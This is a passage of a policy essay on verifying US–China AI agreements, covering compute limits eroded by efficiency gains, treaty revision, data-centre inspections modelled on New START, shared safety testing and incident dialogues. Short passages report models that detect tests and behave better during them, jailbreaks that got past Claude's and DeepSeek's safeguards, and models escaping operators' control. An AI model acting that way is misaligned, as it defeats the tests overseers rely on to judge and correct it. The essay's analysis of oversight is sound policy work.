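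In the earlier illustration, a seven-month lead would be worth 7. A 50% chance of exposure would deter a government from cheating to gain that lead, but a 30% chance would not. But these lags come from a race in which nobody was holding back. A state that cheated on an agreement would keep advancing while its rivals had stopped, and they might not resume until they discovered the violation. Followers have also had help that could end. 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American chips, and companies that now release open models could stop doing so.

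AI could also make a lead more valuable by doing AI research itself. In a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that software progress might then accelerate even without more chips. Sceptics reply that researchers learn from experiments, which need chips no matter how many researchers are automated.

The same lag in months can represent different amounts of progress, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leader, and research speed doubles for anyone who reaches a certain level of AI. The leader gets there first and makes 14 months' worth of progress at the old speed before the follower arrives. Both then move at double speed, so the follower is still seven months behind, but the gap contains twice as much progress. If research kept speeding up, a lag that looked steady on Epoch's chart could hide a growing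 military advantage.

The record so far supports the short-lead case. But it can't rule out a small chance that a lead would be permanent, which was enough to tip the decision in the illustration, and leaders may act on fear of that chance. David Sacks, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the country slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about losing makes people overrate selective evidence of Chinese progress. If she is right, governments will also overrate what they could gain by cheating, and reputation will deter them less than the measured gaps suggest.

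### A limit that ages

Rapid progress also weakens a fixed limit on computation, because better methods let developers do more with the same amount. If efficiency triples every year, a run at the limit can achieve after two years what would have taken nine times as much computation at the start.

Estimates of how quickly AI algorithms are becoming more efficient differ widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

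| Estimate | Improvement per year | Effect on a fixed limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | Like a limit 3 times as high |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Amodei | 4 times | 16 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 28 times |

A treaty might slow this progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that most past gains came from methods that help mainly in very large runs, and that efficiency in small runs had improved much more slowly. If they are right, a low limit would stay useful for longer than these figures imply. The draft superintelligence treaty described earlier would also ban some kinds of AI research, but such a ban would be harder to check because research needs less equipment than a large training run.

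An outdated limit makes reputation less useful. If a state can build a dangerous model without breaking the rule, partners can no longer learn much about its restraint from its record of compliance. Guzman also accepts that a state loses little reputation by ignoring a rule that everyone regards as obsolete.

### Treaties and model generations

Governments have usually taken years to make or change arms-control agreements. The last column below shows how outdated a fixed limit would have become in that time if efficiency had improved threefold a year.

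| Agreement or change | Time taken | Effect on a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, from first talks to entry into force (1969–72) | Nearly 3 years | Like a limit 24 times as high |
| INF Treaty, same (1981–88) | 6½ years | About 1,300 times |
| New START, same (2009–11) | 21 months | 7 times |
| ABM Treaty cut from two defended sites to one, from signature to entry into force (1974–76) | Almost 2 years | 8 times |
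| Novichok nerve agents added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, from proposal to effect (2018–20) | 20 months | 6 times |

New START was completed quickly, but if the top place on Epoch's index changed hands every seven weeks, it would have done so about 13 times before the treaty entered into force. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Most such releases are small improvements, so a treaty need not respond to each one, but it would have to respond to their combined effect. Governments can reach agreement much faster when they leave out whatever is hard to check. The final talks on the 1963 test ban, which exempted underground explosions, took less than two weeks.

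One remedy is to schedule revisions in advance. A limit would drift by no more than a factor of three between yearly reviews, and by less than a factor of two between reviews held every six months. But a review does not guarantee a revision. Non-Proliferation Treaty members have held review conferences every five years without ever amending the treaty. If every party has to agree, a state that benefits from the outdated limit can block a new one.

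The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals avoids this by letting a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The change binds every member about six months after formal notice. The United States and China are unlikely to let a majority decide how far they may develop AI, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals may be a more realistic model. Under that procedure, governments did not have to ratify the addition of Novichok agents individually, although Russia agreed to it only after members had also accepted a Russian proposal.

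Short terms put the burden on those who want to keep an agreement, because it ends unless the parties renew it. Frequent renewals would also make reputation matter sooner. A president with two years left in office may ignore losses that fall on a successor, but not tougher terms at a renewal next spring. However, the parties may fail to renew and be left without an agreement, as happened with New START. A government that doesn't expect another renewal may also cheat before the agreement ends, because it has no renewal to protect.

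The parties could agree at the start on an automatic formula that divides the limit by three every year, with no further negotiation. Violations would stay easy to define, since everyone would know next year's limit in advance. But the formula could be badly wrong. If efficiency improved 1.8 times a year, then after two years a run at the limit could do only about a third of what the parties had first allowed. If it improved 5.3 times a year, the same run could do three times as much as they had first allowed.

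A falling limit would also be harder to enforce. On the earlier figures, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 32 megawatts, well above the 10 or so that satellites can reliably detect. Dividing the limit by three each year would reduce the power needed to about 11 megawatts after one year and under 4 after two. As the limit fell to keep pace with the technology, cheating would therefore be less likely to be exposed, unless chip tracking and inspections made up for the loss of satellite detection. With less risk of exposure, reputation would be less able to deter a state from cheating for a short lead.

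Governments could instead limit what models can do. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal partly does this by including how well a model predicts text. Such a limit would stay effective longer than a limit on computation, because developers could not use more efficient methods to build more capable models under the same rule. However, monitors can estimate computation from chips and electricity, but they would need a rival's permission to test a model's abilities.

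## Inspection and shared safety testing between rivals

A government may never learn that a rival has trained a secret model, but it knows within hours if the rival turns its inspectors away or misses an agreed test. This suggests reputation should work better for duties that states perform in front of each other than for limits they could exceed in private. In the earlier numerical example, a training run at a hidden site carried an expected loss of only 5.4 in future agreements. A state that turns away an inspector risks nearly the full loss of 18, because nobody doubts that it refused.

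However, a state with something to hide can show inspectors round one building and train its model in another. Its expected loss is then 5.4 again, unless the visits help expose the other building. A duty to admit inspectors is therefore good at preventing open refusals, but it deters secret training only if it makes the training harder to hide.

Some promises cover conduct that other states cannot observe. Neither the United States nor China has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who broke the rule would probably do so in a command post, where no foreigner would see it.

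### Routine access under New START

New START shows how rivals can make access routine. Ten of the 18 inspections it allowed each side every year were at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were at places that held only undeployed weapons. A visit to a missile base went as follows:

1. The two sides exchanged lists every six months that gave the location and identification number of each missile and bomber. Between lists, each notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status.
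2. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but named the base only after the team had landed.
3. The hosts stopped moving the relevant weapons at that base and took the team there.
4. They told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could put covers over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

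By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The notifications were easy to send, but inspectors could compare them with what they found, so sending a false one was risky.

Because of the quota, neither side had to give a reason for a visit. UN inspectors in Iraq often chose sites they found suspicious, which let Iraq present its refusals as resistance to spying. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of breaking it. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, although inspectors made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants. Governments seem much more willing to use a right of access when doing so doesn't amount to an accusation.

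Random checks are more likely to find large violations than small ones. If a state puts extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and inspectors check ten missiles a year at random, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. If the state overloads only 1%, the chance falls to about 10%.

Nobody disputed that Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022. Russia argued that Western visa and flight restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, which Washington denied. The State Department could call the refusal a violation, but it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022, and exceeding that limit would have mattered more for American security.

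### Inspecting a data centre

A similar procedure could work for data centres. Each government would declare its large sites and the number of AI chips at each, and notify the other when it moved chips or opened a new site. Inspectors would use their quota to pick a site at short notice, count the chips in a randomly chosen hall and compare serial numbers with the declaration.

Counting chips would reveal how much computing power a country had and where. Inspectors might also learn how the site was guarded, who its customers were and whether it did military work. The most valuable secret would be the model's internal numbers, called weights, since anyone who copied them would have the model without paying to train it.

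New START's covers worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads, and inspectors could count warheads without seeing them. A limit on training runs is harder to check this way because counting chips doesn't show what they computed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect unrelated secrets during a challenge inspection by, among other things, logging off its computers, but in a data centre the computers are what inspectors come to check. Inspectors who only counted chips would put few secrets at risk and could confirm the list of chips, but to check the limit on training runs they would need records or the chip features and sensors discussed earlier.

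An agreement could define several violations that inspectors would notice on the spot, such as a late start, a locked hall, chips moved after the team named the site, or a wrong count. Other states would learn of these only if one of the two governments told them. New START kept most detailed information confidential. An AI agreement could protect secrets and still inform outsiders by publishing how many visits each side requested and how many the other granted.

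Private ownership of most American data centres also makes inspection harder. Under the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company can insist on a warrant before it admits inspectors, and the president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If an AI treaty contained the same national security exception, a president could use it without violating the treaty. The refusal could still look suspicious to China, but it would damage America's reputation for compliance less than a violation would.

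### Running agreed safety tests

A safety test is a set of questions or tasks that shows whether a model can help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, or whether it escapes its operators' control. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that a neutral body set standards for three risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model against these standards before release, including Chinese open-weight models. The United States could require companies that distribute foreign models to host only those that pass. Developers would then comply to keep their customers, so the scheme would rely less on reputation.

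Sharing methods reveals less than giving a rival access to a model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider how much joint research could spread dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

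Government AI safety institutes have already tested models together, but only with institutes from friendly countries. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined whether the models could help with biological research, hacking and software development. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of the American institute's cybersecurity exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The testers also got round Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. The developers had volunteered for these tests.

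That November a wider network of institutes, which included France, Japan, Kenya and Singapore but not China, held its first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1. The members found that seemingly small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. In a later exercise led by Singapore, they tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. If allies trying to run the same test get different scores, a discrepancy between American and Chinese results is weak evidence that either side cheated.

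Allowing a rival to run its own tests would also put secrets at risk. The most useful test questions about biological weapons are dangerous to share, and an attacker could use the answers to find a model's weaknesses. A tester could also save large numbers of answers and use them to train a copy of the model, a practice called distillation. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. In June 2026, Washington also barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models for several weeks. A government that worried about foreign access would be unlikely to invite Chinese testers in before a model's release.

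| | Foreign inspectors in data centres | Agreed safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| What each side shares | Locations, chip counts, perhaps readings from approved instruments | Methods and results, perhaps access to the model |
| Secrets at risk | Site security, customers, military work, model weights | Dangerous test questions, a model's weaknesses, answers that help to copy it |
| Violations that are obvious at once | Refusing or delaying a visit | Missing a test date or withholding a result |
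| Violations that are easy to hide | Training at an undeclared site | Testing a different version, training the model on the questions, reporting only the best attempt |
| Who notices first | The inspectors | The other side's testers, or anyone if the model is public |

### When the results are selective

In April 2025 Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 model in a popular public ranking and released a different one. Researchers later found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the ranking before the launch. The ranking was a commercial contest, but a developer facing an international safety test could do the same. If each version has an independent 30% chance of passing, a developer that tries five versions has an 83% chance that at least one will pass.

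Rules requiring developers to register each test before running it and publish every result would make this harder. So would a rule requiring them to give testers a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. But someone would still need access to the model in use to check that it matches the code.

Testers can be selective too. In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The result may well be right, but a Chinese official could reasonably suspect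 that the institute had chosen comparisons that favored American models, and other governments might discount its findings for the same reason.

A test can also give the wrong result when everyone involved is honest. Some models can detect a test and behave better during it. If a model passes and later does something dangerous, other governments may not be able to tell whether the developer rigged the test, the model behaved better because it detected the test, or the test was poor. Only rigging is evidence that a government or a company breaks its promises.

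### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer form of oversight in September 2026. An independent evaluator would work inside each leading laboratory, with about the same access as an employee, and monitor models during training. Agreed checkpoints would apply once a model showed certain dangerous abilities. No American law requires laboratories to admit such evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

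An evaluator who was present throughout training would be much harder to fool than one who received a finished model. She could see how many versions the company had made and which one it had sent for testing. She would also know the same day if the company stopped admitting her.

Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that China has no equivalent. Its binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms and require security assessments before launch. A separate government-backed framework covers some of the dangers that worry American laboratories, including models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is only guidance, and it gives no outside evaluator a right to remain in a laboratory.

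The Chinese state may therefore know a good deal about how its companies train their public models, but foreign governments would have to rely on what it told them. Similarly, an American evaluator whom Anthropic had admitted voluntarily might reassure Americans, but Chinese officials would want to know who had chosen her, who paid her and what she was free to publish.

The two governments could instead exchange evaluators, but an American with an employee's access to a Chinese laboratory would be well placed to steal its methods. Evaluators from a third country would carry less risk, if both sides could agree on the country. More modestly, each country could appoint its own evaluators and send the other a summary of their findings. That would protect secrets well, but each government would believe the summaries only as far as it trusted the other.

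Zhao also notes that Amodei's essay combines slower development with measures to keep the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Beijing will therefore probably judge the proposal partly by who benefits. Asked about the essay on 14 September, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "threat narratives" and vicious competition but took no position on evaluators.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

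The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to inspections or joint tests. Their public accounts of even this modest agreement differ. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, both governments published texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

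| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The different names matter little, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The different dates could matter more, because a meeting in October would have met the deadline in the American text but not the one in the Chinese text, and the two sides could have disagreed about whether either had missed the deadline.

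Accounts also differed on whether China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said that it had taken place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). But in mid-November, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, still described the first dialogue on AI safety as upcoming. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed continued talks with Washington but said that China wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

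On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not commit to limiting AI development. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the 27 November meeting took place or produced anything.

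Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks (2026) that these steps are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and nobody verifies or enforces them. She doubts the great powers will accept more for now, partly because they don't want to give up a technology whose military value they can't yet judge.

She still thinks such measures are worth having, and cites examples from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they added centres for exchanging nuclear messages, which they later opened to warnings about cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 President Obama used this link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

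Lonergan accepts that voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Talks can also become an end in themselves. But she points out that departures from expected behaviour can give early warning of trouble, even if the measure cannot prevent it.

An incident channel obliges each government to answer the other's calls and to report its own incidents, and a failure to answer is much easier to detect than a failure to report. The caller knows at once if no one answers. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and the Pentagon said so publicly. But if a Chinese or American AI model escapes its developer's control and that country's government says nothing, the other government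 can't know that a call was due until it learns of the incident some other way.

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller structure, in which technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would meet in subgroups and review incidents. A government that expects to be questioned about an incident in these reviews would have more reason to report it promptly.

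Researchers from both countries have also considered how the dialogue might lead to promises that each side can check. Shih and colleagues argue that verification could widen the scope for US-China cooperation, and they examine how to turn general goals into concrete, checkable claims. For instance, each government can interpret "keep AI under human control" as it likes, but it can check, at least in part, whether the other side's developers run specified tests before release and send the results within 30 days. Shih and colleagues also want the two countries to work on verification methods that both can trust.

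### What small exchanges can prove

Two governments that can't yet accept inspections can start small by meeting every few months to swap test methods and report incidents. Each exchange gives them a chance to keep a promise that the other can see. Frequent meetings, like frequent treaty renewals, also mean that a refusal has consequences soon.

The American and Chinese militaries already have such a routine. Under a 1998 agreement, their officers meet to discuss safety at sea. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, reviewed how the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft had worked over the past year, and settled the topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). There is also an unofficial series of talks on AI. At the 13th round, in November 2025, more than 30 participants discussed how to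 rank AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Shared definitions will matter if the governments ever have to decide whether someone broke a rule.

Attending meetings is an easy promise to keep, though, so by Guzman's reasoning it earns little trust. Suppose a reliable government attends 99% of meetings and an unreliable one attends 97%. If outsiders start with a 50% belief that a government is reliable, attending ten meetings in a row raises that belief only to 55%, whereas missing a single meeting lowers it from 50% to 25%. On these figures, taking part in small exchanges does little to build trust, but an absence is a fairly good warning that a government may be unreliable.

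Missing a safety meeting may not show that a government is unreliable. In December 2020 Chinese officers failed to appear at a scheduled maritime safety meeting. The American command complained in public, and China replied that the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda. In August 2022 China cancelled the meetings after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. China's absence was public, but it reflected anger over Taiwan more than whether China kept agreements on safety at sea. If reliable and unreliable governments are equally likely to boycott a meeting during a political quarrel, outsiders cannot use an absence to tell them apart.

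Agreements can call for actions that reveal more about a government's reliability than attending meetings does. Suppose a reliable government would report an embarrassing accident at one of its own laboratories 60% of the time, and an unreliable one 15% of the time. After one such report, outsiders who had thought the government 50% likely to be reliable would think it 80% likely, a far larger increase than ten meetings would produce. Admitting an inspector to a politically awkward site would be similarly informative. But a government planning to cheat at a decisive moment could also make a few embarrassing disclosures beforehand to gain trust, as Sobel's double agent does by revealing minor secrets.

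Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours a modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each government works on safety at home. This requires less trust than a joint agreement. But it also gives each government fewer promises to keep in front of the other, so it would do less to build a reputation for compliance.

The timing of an exchange affects how much it reveals about a state's commitment. On 17 November, the day after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips, China threatened countermeasures. If Chinese officials still attended the AI dialogue ten days later, their attendance would be better evidence of commitment to it than a meeting in a quiet month. If they stayed away, Washington would have to work out whether they were protesting against the chip rules or had lost interest in AI safety.
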